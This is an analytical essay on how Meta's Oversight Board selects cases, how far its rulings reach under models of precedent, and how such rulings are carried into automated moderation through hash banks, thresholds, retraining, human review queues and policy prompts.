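Under its *Overarching Criteria for Case Selection* (2024), the Oversight Board looks for "precedential impact" and gives priority to seven subjects: elections, crises and conflicts, gender, hate speech against marginalised groups, governments' use of the platforms, fair treatment of users, and automated enforcement. It does not try to draw a random sample.

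The Oversight Board's *Rulebook for Case Review and Policy Guidance* (2024) sets out the steps. Staff filter the appeals using these criteria and narrower ones that the selection committee sets, then read what remains and draw up a longlist. The committee cuts this to a shortlist and sends it to Meta's lawyers, who can remove cases that the bylaws make ineligible, such as those where a ruling could expose Meta to criminal liability. Staff note any earlier rulings relevant to the remaining cases, and the committee chooses among them, by consensus if it can.

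Only eight of the 558,235 cases submitted in 2024 came from Meta, but a Meta referral is far more likely to be selected than a user's appeal. If the Board accepted even one of the eight, a referral's chance of selection was about a thousand times the average. Referrals help the Board find hard questions that Meta already knows about, while users can bring it faults that Meta has missed or would rather not discuss.

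Choosing cases for their importance disadvantages ordinary users. In *The Role of Quasi-Judicial Oversight in Global Tech Platform Governance*, Chu (2026) argues that the Board is less effective than the dispute-settlement bodies that European law now provides for, partly because it cannot offer users much redress. She also criticises it for failing to assess whether its decisions lead to meaningful change.

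The committee cannot select cases involving some kinds of error. The bylaws exclude private messages and spam, among other things, and the Board also cannot review decisions on intellectual-property complaints, or posts in fundraisers and Facebook Dating. For years it also could not hear from users whose accounts Meta had disabled, because users could appeal only decisions about specific posts, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board wants to expand its powers in 2026*.

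According to the digital rights group SMEX, the Oversight Board had been receiving individual complaints about disabled accounts since it began hearing cases in 2020. It first ruled on the subject in June 2026, in a case that came from Meta rather than from those complaints, according to the case numbers on the Board's website.

### Newer sampling designs

Several papers from 2026 offer ways to choose cases that fall between random sampling and hand-picking. Pinterest's system draws a daily sample in which an item is more likely to appear if many people saw it and if a classifier scored it as risky. The system corrects for this by giving an item with ten times the usual chance of selection a tenth of the weight. Because every item has some chance of selection, even if the classifier never scored it, the estimate stays unbiased when the classifier is poor, though it becomes less precise.

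Dobi and colleagues have run this system every day for more than a year. A language model labels the sampled items at less than a tenth of the cost of human review. Its mistakes matter most when violations are rare. If one view in 1,000 goes to forbidden content and the model wrongly flags one harmless view in 1,000, about half of its flags are false alarms. Pinterest therefore checks the model against experts' labels, and a small panel could do this too.

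Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that auditors of AI systems often examine 10 to 50 cases. The Board's yearly output is close to this range. Their method lets the auditor choose each case in light of the last one and stop at any time. The auditor tries to disprove the claim that the system performs acceptably in every sizeable group of cases by placing a series of imaginary bets against that claim.

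The company that runs the photo site might claim that at least 90 per cent of its software's removals are correct in every group, while an auditor suspects that only 60 per cent are correct for pictures of statues. She starts with a stake of 1 and draws statue removals at random. Each wrong removal multiplies her stake by 4, because its chance is 40 per cent under her theory and 10 per cent under the company's claim. Each correct removal multiplies the stake by two-thirds (60 over 90). If the company's claim is true, the stake has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20. Four wrong removals and six correct ones bring it to about 22, so these ten cases are enough to reject the claim.

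In experiments, Zhou and colleagues sometimes reached a firm conclusion with as few as 20 observations. The method can prove a fault exists but cannot estimate the system's average performance. An audit that finds nothing shows that the system has no faults only if the auditor was good enough to find any that existed.

The random draw within the group is essential, because ten statue removals a committee picked for looking absurd would prove nothing about statue removals in general. The Oversight Board could choose a topic for its importance and then draw the posts at random, but its rulebook has no such step.

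*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) has a more ambitious goal, and its method keeps the rate of errors that escape review below a chosen target while checking as few decisions as possible. An auditor sees a stream of AI decisions, each with a score for the AI's confidence, and must choose which ones to check. The method assumes that an audit always finds and corrects any error in the decision.

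This method corrects decisions in bulk, and a small panel could not use it alone. If Meta makes 200,000 wrongful removals a day, its reviewers must check at least 100,000 removals a day to correct half of them, even if every one they check is wrongful.

### Learning from the cases left alone

A higher court can also learn from decisions it declines to review. In Deborah Beim's model, from *Learning in the Judicial Hierarchy* (2017), a higher court is looking for the best legal rule and the lower courts have information that it lacks. The higher court learns what a lower court knew by reviewing its decision, but it can also infer something about that information from the result alone. Beim found that the higher court prefers to review moderate decisions.

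Suppose a lower court runs two tests on a new police scanner. It allows the scanner everywhere if both tests go well, bans it if both go badly, and allows limited use if the results are mixed. A higher court can infer both results from a ban or full approval without reviewing the case. Limited use doesn't reveal which test went badly, so that is the decision worth reviewing. In the auditing model, the higher court should look for suspicious decisions instead, because it is trying to catch disobedience.

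A classifier's closest equivalent to a moderate decision is a score near the removal threshold. Reviewing posts with such scores would help settle where the threshold should be, but it would not reveal the classifier's highly confident errors, such as scoring a statue as almost certainly a naked person.

The Oversight Board could also learn from the half a million appeals it turns down each year. Its staff already give the selection committee statistics about the cases that didn't make the longlist. A sudden rise in appeals about one word or one country would be a useful clue to errors, provided that the Board allows for errors affecting people who tend not to appeal.

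The Supreme Court also often waits for several courts of appeals to work on a new question before taking it up, which lawyers call percolation. The justices can then compare the arguments and see how each rule works in practice. Agreement among the lower courts is also evidence that their answer is right, as long as they reasoned independently. If each of three courts has a 30 per cent chance of getting a question wrong, and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong only 2.7 per cent of the time. If two of them copy the first, all three will be wrong 30 per cent of the time.

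When one model makes every decision, consistent results are not independent agreement, and the review body has no disagreements to help it identify hard questions. The operator could create some disagreement by running an older model or a competitor's model on the same posts and sending reviewers the cases where the results differ. Human appeal staff are another source of disagreement, although Agarwal and colleagues point out that these staff share the platform's policies, training and tools with the system they check.

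Europe's dispute-settlement bodies may be the closest substitute for a set of lower courts, because several separate organisations judge the same platforms' decisions. Chu wants them to adopt a uniform framework for their rulings. This would make outcomes more predictable for users, but also remove some of the disagreement that a higher body could learn from.

### Are single cases the wrong thing to review?

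In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), the legal scholar Evelyn Douek argues that finding and correcting mistakes in single posts cannot provide the continuous, proactive governance that a content moderation system this large and changeable needs. She wants regulators to examine the choices companies make "upstream of any individual case".

A removal threshold is one such choice. Suppose a classifier removes 10,000 posts a day, of which 9,000 break the rules and 1,000 do not. A higher threshold would leave up 600 of the 1,000, but also 3,000 of the 9,000. One of the 600 reaches a review body, which rightly restores it. That case cannot show whether the company should raise the threshold, because the file does not include the 3,000 rule-breaking posts that would then stay up. The company may even have known about the 600 wrongful removals and accepted them in order to catch the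 3,000.

Klonick (2023), in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, disputes the need to choose between cases and systems. She replies that scholars had been describing content moderation as a system for two decades. She argues that even if they had paid too much attention to individual decisions, those decisions would still be essential parts of the system, and nobody can understand the whole without getting the parts right.

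Her reply suggests that a panel can use a case as a probe, following one post through the system and asking what flagged it, whether a person looked at it, what the user was told and what happened to the appeal. This can expose an upstream choice that outsiders didn't know about, which they could then investigate with a proper sample. In *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, Douek (2024) doubts the Board's legitimacy but credits it with making opaque processes inside Meta more visible and with meaningful reforms.

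The 2026 ruling on disabled accounts is a good test of the idea. The Board upheld the ban on an account that had posted severe threats of violence, so there was no error to correct. It still used the case to criticise how Meta disables accounts in general. The Oversight Board's *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case* lists principles including clear rules, detailed reasons, disclosure of any role for automation, and fair appeals.

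But the banned account could not have shown that other users were losing their accounts unfairly. According to SMEX, the Board based that finding on more than 750 public comments and on the complaints it had received over the years. These came from people who chose to write in, so they are good evidence that the problems exist but not of how common the problems are. A random sample of a few hundred disabled accounts would have given the Board a rough estimate.

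## How far one ruling reaches

A ruling changes other cases only if it also decides them, and lawyers have long disagreed about when it does. The part of a ruling that binds later cases is its holding. Later courts may ignore the rest of the opinion, which consists of passing remarks called dicta. A court faced with a binding precedent can follow it or distinguish it by pointing to a relevant difference between the cases that justifies a different result.

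### Holdings and passing remarks

Most American courts treat a statement as a holding only if it was necessary for the outcome. Tyler (2020), in *The Adjudicative Model of Precedent*, shows that the Supreme Court has used at least four meanings of "necessary". In one example, a law bans vehicles from a park, and a court throws out the conviction of a woman who rode a tricycle there, reasoning that human-powered objects are not vehicles. The next defendant rode a bicycle. If the holding is only that the first case's facts lead to its outcome, the second court can still convict, perhaps on the ground that tricycles are slower. If the holding is the first court's main reason, the cyclist goes free. On the other two readings, a holding is any proposition whose opposite would have changed the result, or any step in the court's reasoning toward that result.

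The Ninth Circuit (the federal appeals court for the western states) and the courts of four states define a holding more broadly, as any ruling that expressly resolves an issue in the case. Tyler found that after the Ninth Circuit adopted this definition in the early 2000s, it became more likely to follow its own precedents when judges disputed whether a statement was a holding. He warns that the definition also tempts judges to settle questions too early and may give a court's outliers more influence. His evidence concerns a court following its own precedents, which is easier to achieve than getting another body to follow them.

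The choice of definition matters a great deal to the Oversight Board. In its 2026 case on disabled accounts, it upheld the ban and set out principles for disabling accounts fairly. Hardly any of those principles were necessary for the outcome, so most American courts would treat them as passing remarks. A body that hears few cases gains more from a broad definition than a busy court does, but its mistakes may last longer because years can pass before it hears another case on the same subject.

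### Dividing up the possible cases

A legal doctrine divides all possible fact patterns into classes and requires courts to treat every case in a class alike. *Rule Creation in a Political Hierarchy* (Carrubba and Clark, 2012) treats a rule as a cut-point on the scale of intrusiveness that the auditing model uses for police searches. In 1928 the Supreme Court held that warrantless wiretapping was not an unconstitutional search, and in 1967 it reversed that position. The second ruling moved the cut-point towards the less intrusive end, so every search between the old cut-point and the new one changed class at once, including searches that no court had yet considered.

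A ruling's reach is clear when cases can be ranked on a single scale. If a search that scores 60 out of 100 for intrusiveness is too intrusive, every search that scores higher is too. But most decisions depend on several facts with no common scale, so it is unclear which later cases rank above the one the court decided.

### Two models of precedent

Researchers in AI and law, a field that builds formal models of legal reasoning, have worked on this problem for decades. They now widely use two models introduced by the philosopher John Horty. Both represent a case as a list of relevant facts, each favouring one side.

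In the result model, a precedent binds only cases that are at least as strong for the side that won. The new case must contain every fact that helped the winner in the old case, and no fact against the winner that the old case lacked. The court's explanation of its decision doesn't affect which cases the precedent binds.

In the reason model, a court's explanation also constrains later courts. A court that decides for one side because of certain facts ranks those facts above everything on the other side of that case, and later courts must not contradict that ranking. Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, defines a later decision as permissible if adding it to the existing precedents creates no pair of reasons that each outweigh the other.

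Suppose a benefits agency's software stops a woman's payments because the income she reported does not match the tax records. The mismatch counts against paying her, but she has a letter from her employer explaining it and children who depend on her, both of which count in her favour. A review panel orders the agency to pay and gives the letter as its reason.

The next claimant has the same mismatch and a similar letter but no dependants. Under the result model, his claim is weaker than hers, so the software may refuse it. Under the reason model, the software must pay him, because the panel has ruled that the letter outweighs the mismatch, and the mismatch is the only fact against him.

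A third claimant has the mismatch, the letter and dependants, but she also reported her income late. The panel has never weighed a late report against other factors, so under both models the software may refuse.

| New claim | Result model | Reason model |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch, letter, dependants | must pay | must pay |
| Mismatch, letter, dependants, matching bank statements | must pay | must pay |
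| Mismatch, letter | free to refuse | must pay |
| Mismatch, dependants | free to refuse | free to refuse |
| Mismatch, letter, dependants, late report | free to refuse | free to refuse |

Let F be the facts for payment in the precedent, A the facts against it, and R the part of F that the panel gave as its reason. A new claim has facts F′ for payment and A′ against. With only one precedent, the result model requires payment if F′ contains all of F and A contains all of A′. The reason model uses the same rule with R in place of F. The result model is therefore the special case of the reason model in which the reason includes every fact that favoured the winner, as *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) points out.

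Each favourable fact that the panel leaves out of its reason doubles the number of fact patterns the ruling covers, because a later claim can then have that fact or lack it. If five facts favoured the claimant and the panel relied on only one, the ruling covers 16 times as many patterns as if it had relied on all five. But however short the panel's reason was, the software need not follow the ruling if a later claim has even one new fact against payment.

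The reason model limits how the software may use this freedom. The software may refuse the third claimant because her report was late, but not because of the mismatch, which the letter outweighs. If the software gives only a risk score, the score doesn't show which fact led to the refusal. An engineer could find out by deleting the late report and running the claim again. If the software still refuses, it contradicts the precedent.

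The models can also test a whole system. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) examines a classifier that predicts which side will win a case, to check whether its output is consistent with the precedents. The precedents may conflict. If the panel paid a claimant with a mismatch and a letter but refused one who also had dependants, the result model would require the software both to pay and to refuse a later claim with all three facts.

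### Rereading a precedent

An agency that dislikes the ruling on the letter could also reinterpret it by arguing that the panel accepted the letter only because the woman also had dependants. The ruling would then no longer protect the claimant without dependants.

Mullins calls this restrictive reinterpretation and argues that it is a limited form of overruling, because it removes a ranking that the earlier court made, whereas distinguishing a case only adds one. He proves that if later courts may do this without limit, the reason model becomes equivalent to the result model, since they can narrow every precedent until its reason includes all the facts that favored the winner. Courts sometimes reread precedents in this way. English law once barred employees from recovering damages from their employer when a colleague injured them, and the House of Lords avoided the doctrine by confining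 earlier cases to colleagues engaged in the same activity.

The agency could reach the same result by treating the lack of dependants as a new fact against payment. That is reasonable in some cases, but the absence of a fact is often neutral. Mullins gives the example of a company suing a rival for stealing trade secrets. Evidence that the rival bribed an employee helps the company's case, but the absence of a bribe does not help the rival. Missing information also does not prove that a fact is absent. The dependants field on a claim form might be blank because the claimant has none or because nobody asked, so software that reads every blank as "none" will find false differences between cases.

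If a court of appeals goes too far in distinguishing a case from a precedent, the losing side can at least read the court's reasons and challenge them in a petition. Claimants don't have that chance if an agency's engineers narrow a ruling in a design document that claimants never see.

### Narrow and broad rulings

A panel can give a broad or narrow reason for its ruling. Suppose the agency's software refuses 1,000 claims a month that have both an income mismatch and an employer's letter, and that 900 of these deserve payment. Of the 1,000 claimants, 400 have dependants, and 380 of those deserve payment.

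Under a broad ruling that a letter is enough, the system would pay all 1,000 claimants, including 100 who should get nothing. Under a narrow ruling that a letter is enough for claimants with dependants, it would pay 400, 20 of them by mistake, and wrongly refuse 520 others. That is 540 mistakes, compared with 100 under the broad ruling. But the narrow ruling leads to 80 fewer wrongful payments in exchange for 520 more wrongful refusals, so it is better if a wrongful payment does more than 6.5 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal.

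The panel will rarely have these figures. It has seen one claimant with a genuine letter, and it can't infer from one case how many other letters are genuine. The share of genuine letters may also fall after the ruling, because a guarantee of payment gives people a reason to forge them. A narrow ruling limits the damage from a wrong guess, and the panel can extend it later if another suitable case arrives.

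Panels also have to choose between rules and standards. A rule depends on facts that anyone can check, such as whether the employer signed the letter within the past three months. A standard requires a judgement, such as deciding whether the claimant has credibly explained the mismatch. The rule is easy to program and audit, but it excludes a claimant whose honest letter is a day too old. The standard covers her and people with payslips or bank statements instead of a letter. However, two caseworkers may apply it differently, and software can apply it only after someone has decided what counts as credible.

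The person who applies the panel's standard usually works for the operator. Kim (2007), in *Lower Court Discretion*, argues that law inevitably leaves lower courts some discretion, so a court can comply with precedent without following the Supreme Court's preferences. An agency could likewise accept the standard in good faith and set a credibility threshold the panel would consider far too high. The standard formally reaches further, but the agency decides many of the cases it covers.

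A panel can combine the two by ruling that a recent letter is enough unless the agency has specific evidence of forgery. Engineers can program the first part, and a person reviews the small number of claims that fall under the exception. The agency could also use the exception to avoid the ruling, so someone would need to track how often the agency uses it.

### When the lower court writes the rule

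The Supreme Court hears about 0.02 per cent of the cases filed in federal courts, so lower courts write much of the law. Carrubba and Clark extended the auditing model by letting the lower court announce a rule as well as a result. The higher court sees both before deciding whether to review the case, and if it does, it can replace both. Unlike in the earlier model, the lower court isn't embarrassed by reversal and dislikes it only because it may lose the rule or the result it wanted.

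Suppose the higher court is deciding whether to review a ruling on a search. It prefers a cut-point of 0, but the lower court tolerates more intrusive searches and has announced a higher cut-point, r. If the higher court leaves the decision alone, it loses r² points for the bad rule, plus 1 point if the result is also wrong. If it reviews the decision, it loses 1 point but corrects the rule and any error in the result.

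Suppose the lower court announces a cut-point of 0.9 and excludes the evidence. The search must have scored at least 0.9, so the higher court would have excluded the evidence too. It objects only to the rule, for a loss of 0.81, and lets the decision stand. Now suppose the lower court announces 0.8, which is closer to what the higher court wants, and admits the evidence. The search may have scored between 0 and 0.8, where the higher court would exclude the evidence. If the chance of this is 40 per cent, the expected loss is 0.64 + 0.40 = 1.04, and the higher court reviews the case.

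The higher court has therefore reviewed the better rule and left the worse one in force. Carrubba and Clark found that higher courts can knowingly tolerate rules far from their own preferences, and that the chance of review does not rise steadily as the higher and lower courts' preferences move apart. Their data on American courts supported the second finding.

An operator also writes rules, in its reviewers' internal guidance and its software's settings, and it could use a good result in one case to protect a bad rule. Meta could restore a sympathetic user's post as soon as the Oversight Board picks the case, but keep the guidance that led to the removal. The Board can still rule on the case and criticise the guidance, though it may have less reason to spend months on it. Carrubba and Clark also assume that the lower court's result follows from its announced rule. A company's software may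 not follow the company's published rules, so a panel may approve a rule that the software doesn't apply.

### The Oversight Board's parallel-context clause

Under the Oversight Board's governing documents, its rulings apply to fewer posts than they would under either model of precedent. Beyond the post in the case, a ruling can require action only on "identical content with parallel context". The result model would also cover a different post with a stronger claim to stay up. If the Board restored a photograph of a nude statue, the result model would protect a more modest photograph of another statue, but the Board's rule would not, because the photographs are not identical.

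Meta decides what counts as identical and what counts as parallel. *Responding to the Oversight Board's First Decisions* (Bickert, 2021), written when Bickert was Facebook's vice president of content policy, describes the process. The policy team reads the Board's decision and defines both terms for that case, and the operations team then investigates how to apply the decision at scale. If the Board orders the removal of a post with a certain image, Facebook may remove other posts that share the image with the same sentiment, but it would leave up a post that condemns the image. The distinction is sensible, because removing every copy would punish people who share the image to criticise it. But Meta is still interpreting the ruling in a case it lost, and the Board has no formal power to approve its definitions.

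The promise to act on parallel posts is also weak. Under the Oversight Board's 2023 charter, when Meta identifies such posts it must respond by "analyzing whether it is technically and operationally feasible" to extend the decision to them. Read literally, this commits Meta only to an analysis. The original 2019 charter has the same wording apart from the company's name. Facebook announced alongside that charter that the Board would have the right to ask for a decision to cover other copies, but the charter's list of the Board's powers does not include this right.

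The Oversight Board's bylaws are firmer, because they require Meta to search for parallel posts and, if it judges that it has the capacity, to act on them "promptly". They set a deadline for acting on the post in the case itself, but not for parallel posts. Meta says on its website that it applies decisions to parallel posts when this is "technically and operationally possible", and that some posts are similar but not similar enough for its systems to identify.

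The firmer wording in the bylaws is also easier to change than the charter. Amending the charter requires the agreement of Meta, a majority of the trustees and a majority of the Board. Meta can amend this part of the bylaws after consulting the Board, with the consent of the trustees as managers of the Board's company. Two-thirds of the Board's members must agree only if the change would take away an authority the Board already has, and Meta's duty to search for copies might not count as such an authority.

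The phrase "technically and operationally feasible" gives Meta two possible excuses. A search may be technically infeasible because the software cannot recognise an edited copy or tell praise from condemnation. It may be operationally infeasible because the software finds 40,000 candidates that need a human reader and Meta judges that it cannot spare the staff. The charter says more generally that Meta's support for the Board depends on a "reasonable allocation" of its resources. An outsider would need Meta's test results to challenge the first excuse and its staffing plans to challenge the second.

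When the Board restores a post, the clause, read literally, also does not require Meta to bring back identical posts it has already removed, because it covers parallel content that "remains" on the platform. That wording suits an order to remove a post. Bickert did say that Facebook would let new copies stay up after a ruling to restore one.

In a 2021 case about Abdullah Öcalan, the imprisoned founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party, the Board discovered that Facebook had for three years lost its internal guidance on an exception to its rules. Facebook restored the post but told the Board that it was "not technically feasible" to see how many other posts moderators had removed because they did not know about the exception, according to *Facebook oversight board abdullah ocalan dangerous entities exception lost*. Those posts were probably not identical, so the clause would not have covered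 them even if Facebook had found them.

The clause is most useful for viral material. If 50,000 people share the same video with the same approving caption, a ruling on one copy could settle all 50,000. It does very little for the statues. If the photo site removes 10,000 pictures of statues a day and only five are copies of the one in the case, a clause like this would cover just those five.

### How many questions fifty rulings could settle

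Issuing 50 rulings a year settles fewer than 50 disputed questions. In 2024, Meta had already conceded the result in 31 of the Board's 65 decisions. At that rate, the result would still be in dispute in about 26 of 50 rulings. Counting case numbers instead of rulings would overstate the total further, because the Board sometimes decides several appeals together. In 2026, it decided five appeals about slurs used in a positive context together, and did the same with four about graphic posts meant to raise awareness.

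Some questions also need several rulings. To place a cutoff on a scale from 0 to 100 to within one unit, a panel needs seven rulings if it always picks a case in the middle of the remaining gap, so fifty rulings could settle seven such questions. If the answer to a question depends on five yes-or-no facts, there are 32 possible combinations, and ruling on each one separately would take most of the panel's year. The panel will usually need fewer rulings, because a ruling for a weak claim also settles the stronger ones.

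*Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) estimates how many precedents it would take to settle a whole field, American trade secret law. A standard model of the field uses 26 facts, which can combine in about 67 million ways (2²⁶), so a lawyer can almost always find some difference between a new case and an old one. But the facts fall into separate issues, such as whether the owner took steps to keep the information secret, and no issue depends directly on more than five facts or sub-issues. If cases are compared issue by issue, fewer than 150 precedents would be enough even under the result model, and substantially fewer under the reason model.

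A panel issuing 50 rulings a year could therefore settle a field like this in about three years, if every ruling addressed a new combination and later panels followed the earlier ones. If Meta's rules contained twenty such fields, settling them all would take about sixty years under the result model, and Meta would rewrite many of the rules before the panel finished.

But the Board doesn't need to settle every question, because some cause far more errors than others. By the earlier rough estimate, Meta makes 200,000 wrongful removals a day. If each of 26 disputed questions caused a different 1 per cent of these, answering all 26 correctly could prevent up to 52,000 of them a day, provided that Meta applied the answers to every post they covered. If each caused 0.01 per cent, the maximum would be 520 a day.

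## How a ruling gets into an automated system

An engineer can put a ruling into software by changing a store of known images, a threshold, the training examples, the policy text, a library of past rulings, or the queue of posts that people check by hand. These changes differ in which parallel cases they cover, what mistakes they cause, and how long they last.

### Matching banks

A matching bank stores items that have already been judged, and software compares posts with them to give copies the same treatment. When reviewers add a picture to one of Meta's banks, software converts it into a hash, a string of data that works like a fingerprint. Depending on the bank, Meta's software then deletes matching posts, covers them with a warning screen, or ignores them because reviewers have found the picture harmless. Some banks check only new uploads, while others also scan posts already on the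 platform.

The simplest way to carry out a ruling on a picture is for an engineer to delete its entry from the bank of pictures to be removed. The software then stops removing copies of it, and no retraining is needed. But the change covers only copies. If the software requires a very close match, a cropped version counts as a new picture. With a looser match, it may treat two different cartoons drawn on the same template as the same picture. It also compares pictures without reading captions, so it cannot tell praise from condemnation. The change lasts until someone adds the picture to the bank again.

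One wrong entry in a bank can lead an automated system to remove a post, as happened in Colombia. In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user there posted a cartoon that imitated the national police crest and showed three officers beating a person on the ground. According to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), Meta's software removed it sixteen months later because a reviewer had mistakenly added the cartoon to a bank for criminal organisations, even though Meta's procedure for such banks requires two reviewers to agree. Only three people had viewed the post before its removal.

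The software also removed other copies. Users appealed 215 of these removals and won 210 of the appeals, but the cartoon stayed in the bank. Meta's appeals staff had therefore made 210 corrections without any steering. The user whose case reached the Board had lost their appeal because Meta decided that the cartoon broke a different rule, on violence and incitement.

Meta already had an alert for this kind of mistake, and the successful appeals triggered it at around the time of the removal. An engineering team received the alert, but the cartoon was still in the bank a month later, when the Oversight Board raised the case. Meta then restored the remaining copies and cancelled the penalties on users' accounts. It counted the removals but barred the Board from publishing the number. By the time the Board ruled in September 2022, Meta had nothing left to change for the cartoon itself, so the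 Board affected the copies more by selecting the case than by ruling on it.

The Board also recommended that Meta recheck banked items that cause many successful appeals, limit how long a wrong entry can stay in a bank, and publish error rates. In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, Meta agreed in part to the first and promised to work towards time limits for every bank, but declined to publish the error rates. It also expected more teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses enforcement against a group of items after a small number of successful appeals, if a large enough share of the appeals succeed. With a breaker set at ten successes, Meta would probably have stopped removing the cartoon after ten or eleven appeals.

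The Oversight Board says in its five-year report that Meta later set up a team to manage the banks better, which led to a mechanism for detecting spikes in wrongly banked content. Better detection may help, but in this case nobody acted on the alert. The circuit breaker seems more useful, because it stops the removals before anyone reads the alert.

Outsiders know little about the banks. The digital rights group CDT (2022) told the Board that it was unclear whether Meta's bank included hashes from a database that technology companies share to counter terrorism. If companies share a wrong entry, a ruling against one of them will not remove it from the others' banks.

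### Thresholds

A classifier scores each post, and the operator decides what to do at each score. Typically the software leaves low-scoring posts alone, sends mid-scoring ones to a reviewer and removes the highest-scoring ones. The Oversight Board has pressed Meta to explain where it sets these thresholds and says the company has not fully met its requests.

A threshold is a single number, and changing it affects every post the classifier scores, which is too broad for most rulings. Suppose the photo site removes pictures that score 0.90 or more for nudity, and the statue in the ruling scored 0.96. To keep the statue up, the site must raise the threshold above 0.96, which also keeps up every photograph of a nude person that scores between 0.90 and 0.96. With a threshold just above 0.96, the site would still remove another statue that scores 0.98. No threshold can separate statues from people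 if the classifier gives them the same scores.

If a ruling finds that the system removes too much in general, the operator can respond by changing the removal threshold, but more harmful content will then stay up. After Meta tuned its automated filters to reduce wrongful removals, violent and graphic material rose to roughly 0.09 per cent of what users viewed, according to TechRound's account of Meta's report for the first quarter of 2025. Meta attributed part of the rise to the tuning.

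The new setting may also stop working when the operator replaces the classifier. A score of 0.96 from the new model may not mean the same thing as 0.96 from the old one, so engineers have to set the threshold again, and they may not remember that a ruling was the reason for the old threshold.

### Relabelling and retraining

Retraining can teach a classifier a distinction it did not make before. Engineers collect posts like the one in the ruling, change their labels from "remove" to "allow", and train the model again. They need hundreds or thousands of examples, or they must give extra weight to a few.

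The trained model may learn the wrong distinction. If most of the relabelled statues are grey and smooth, the classifier may become less likely to flag anything grey and smooth, including black-and-white photographs of naked people. Engineers cannot see this mistake in the training data, so they have to look for it in the classifier's results.

Suppose the photo site tests its old and new classifiers on the same million pictures. The test set includes 2,000 parallel posts, all of them statues that the old classifier wrongly removed. The new one leaves up 1,600 of these and still removes 400. It also changes the result for 3,000 unrelated pictures. Reviewers find that 900 of those results changed from wrong to right and 2,100 from right to wrong.

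| Posts whose outcome changed | Wrong before, right now | Right before, wrong now |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel posts | 1,600 | 0 |
| Unrelated posts | 900 | 2,100 |
| Total | 2,500 | 2,100 |

The site now makes 400 fewer mistakes in total. If 2,300 of the unrelated changes had been for the worse and 700 for the better, the retraining would have left the total unchanged. If all 3,000 had been for the worse, it would have added 1,400 mistakes, even though it corrected just as many mistakes about statues.

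A review body that counts only the parallel posts will report 80 per cent success in all of these versions. The operator's overall accuracy is no better a guide. In the version in the table, it rises by 0.04 percentage points, which does not reveal the 1,600 corrected decisions on statues or the 2,100 new mistakes. The kind of mistake also matters. Wrongly removing 2,100 harmless landscapes would do less damage than leaving up 2,100 intimate photographs without the subjects' consent.

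The two counts together do not prove that the ruling caused the changes. Companies usually retrain a classifier for several reasons at once, and two versions trained on identical data can classify some posts differently. The cleanest test is to train two new versions that differ only in whether their training data includes the relabelled examples, and to repeat this a few times to see how much the results vary by chance. Only the operator can run this test, and it is expensive.

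The effect lasts only for as long as the relabelled examples stay in the training data.

### Sending posts to human reviewers

Software that cannot apply a ruling may still be able to flag posts the ruling probably covers for a person to review. The software then only has to detect the subject, such as breast cancer, and the reviewer decides whether the exception applies. Reviewing each flagged post takes staff time, and reviewers also make mistakes.

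The Oversight Board's best-known effect on Meta's software came about this way. In October 2020 a user in Brazil posted a pink picture on Instagram for Pink October, an international breast cancer campaign. Five of its eight photographs of symptoms showed uncovered nipples. Facebook's rules allowed such images for breast cancer awareness, but a nudity classifier removed the post without human review. The classifier had failed to recognise the words "Breast Cancer", which appeared on the image in Portuguese, according to the Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*.

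Facebook learned of the mistake only when the Board took the case. It restored the post in December, after the campaign had ended, and argued that the Board should drop the case because the two sides no longer disagreed. The Board refused, and it overturned the removal on 28 January 2021, as Meta's *Case on breast cancer symptoms and nudity* records. The Board also recommended that the company get better at detecting text on images.

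Meta followed that advice. In July 2021, it began using an improved version of the software that looks for breast cancer context in text on Instagram. Between 25 February and 27 March 2023, the change sent 2,500 posts to human review that the software would previously have removed, according to Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer*. Meta also built a health content classifier to recognise images about breast cancer. From 21 March to 18 April 2023, this sent about 1,000 more posts to reviewers, according to the Oversight Board's *Q1 2023 Transparency Report*.

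The Oversight Board's *Growing Our Impact Through Policy* adds these to get 3,500 posts. At the same rate, the two tools would send about 43,000 posts a year to reviewers. This changed how the system treated posts the Board never saw, though the change came from a recommendation and not from the ruling itself.

The figures count posts that reached a reviewer but not how many of them stayed up. The tools saved 3,150 posts in those two periods if reviewers approved 90 per cent of the 3,500, or 1,750 if they approved half.

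The fix also left gaps. The Oversight Board's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content* (2025) reports that Meta removed breast cancer posts by 15 users in 11 countries in October and November 2024, then restored all 15 when the Board asked about them. Six of the posts illustrated symptoms, five showed mastectomy scars and nipple tattoos, and four told personal stories with photographs. Nine of the 15 were on Instagram, where Meta had installed the new tools more than three years earlier.

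Meta had also removed an animated guide to breast self-examination from Facebook nine years after a user posted it. The Oversight Board's *Breast Self-Exam* could not explain why the removal came so late. Meta mentions only Instagram when describing its improved text detection, so the improvement may not have covered Facebook.

No one can judge how well the tools work from sixteen hand-picked mistakes. In 2021 the Oversight Board had asked for a continuing audit of a representative sample of automated removals, which would have helped. Meta said it already did this but published no evidence, and the Board considers the recommendation unaddressed. Meta also declined to guarantee human review of every appeal against an automated nudity decision.

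### Policy text that a language model reads

An operator can have a language model decide cases by giving it the policy and a post and asking whether the post breaks the policy. Palla and colleagues (2025) call this approach *Policy-as-Prompt*, after the prompt, the text a model receives before it answers. The operator can apply a ruling by adding a sentence to the policy, such as "Pictures of statues do not count as nudity."

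The new sentence can affect every post from the moment the operator adds it, and it can cover statues that look nothing like the one in the ruling. A review body can also check it far more easily than a change to a classifier's training data, if the operator shares the prompt. But the model still has to interpret the sentence. It might allow a photograph of a naked performer painted to look like marble, or remove a wax figure because it does not class wax figures as statues. Palla and colleagues warn that results can also depend on how the operator structures and formats the prompt, so an edit that leaves the rule's meaning unchanged may still change outcomes.

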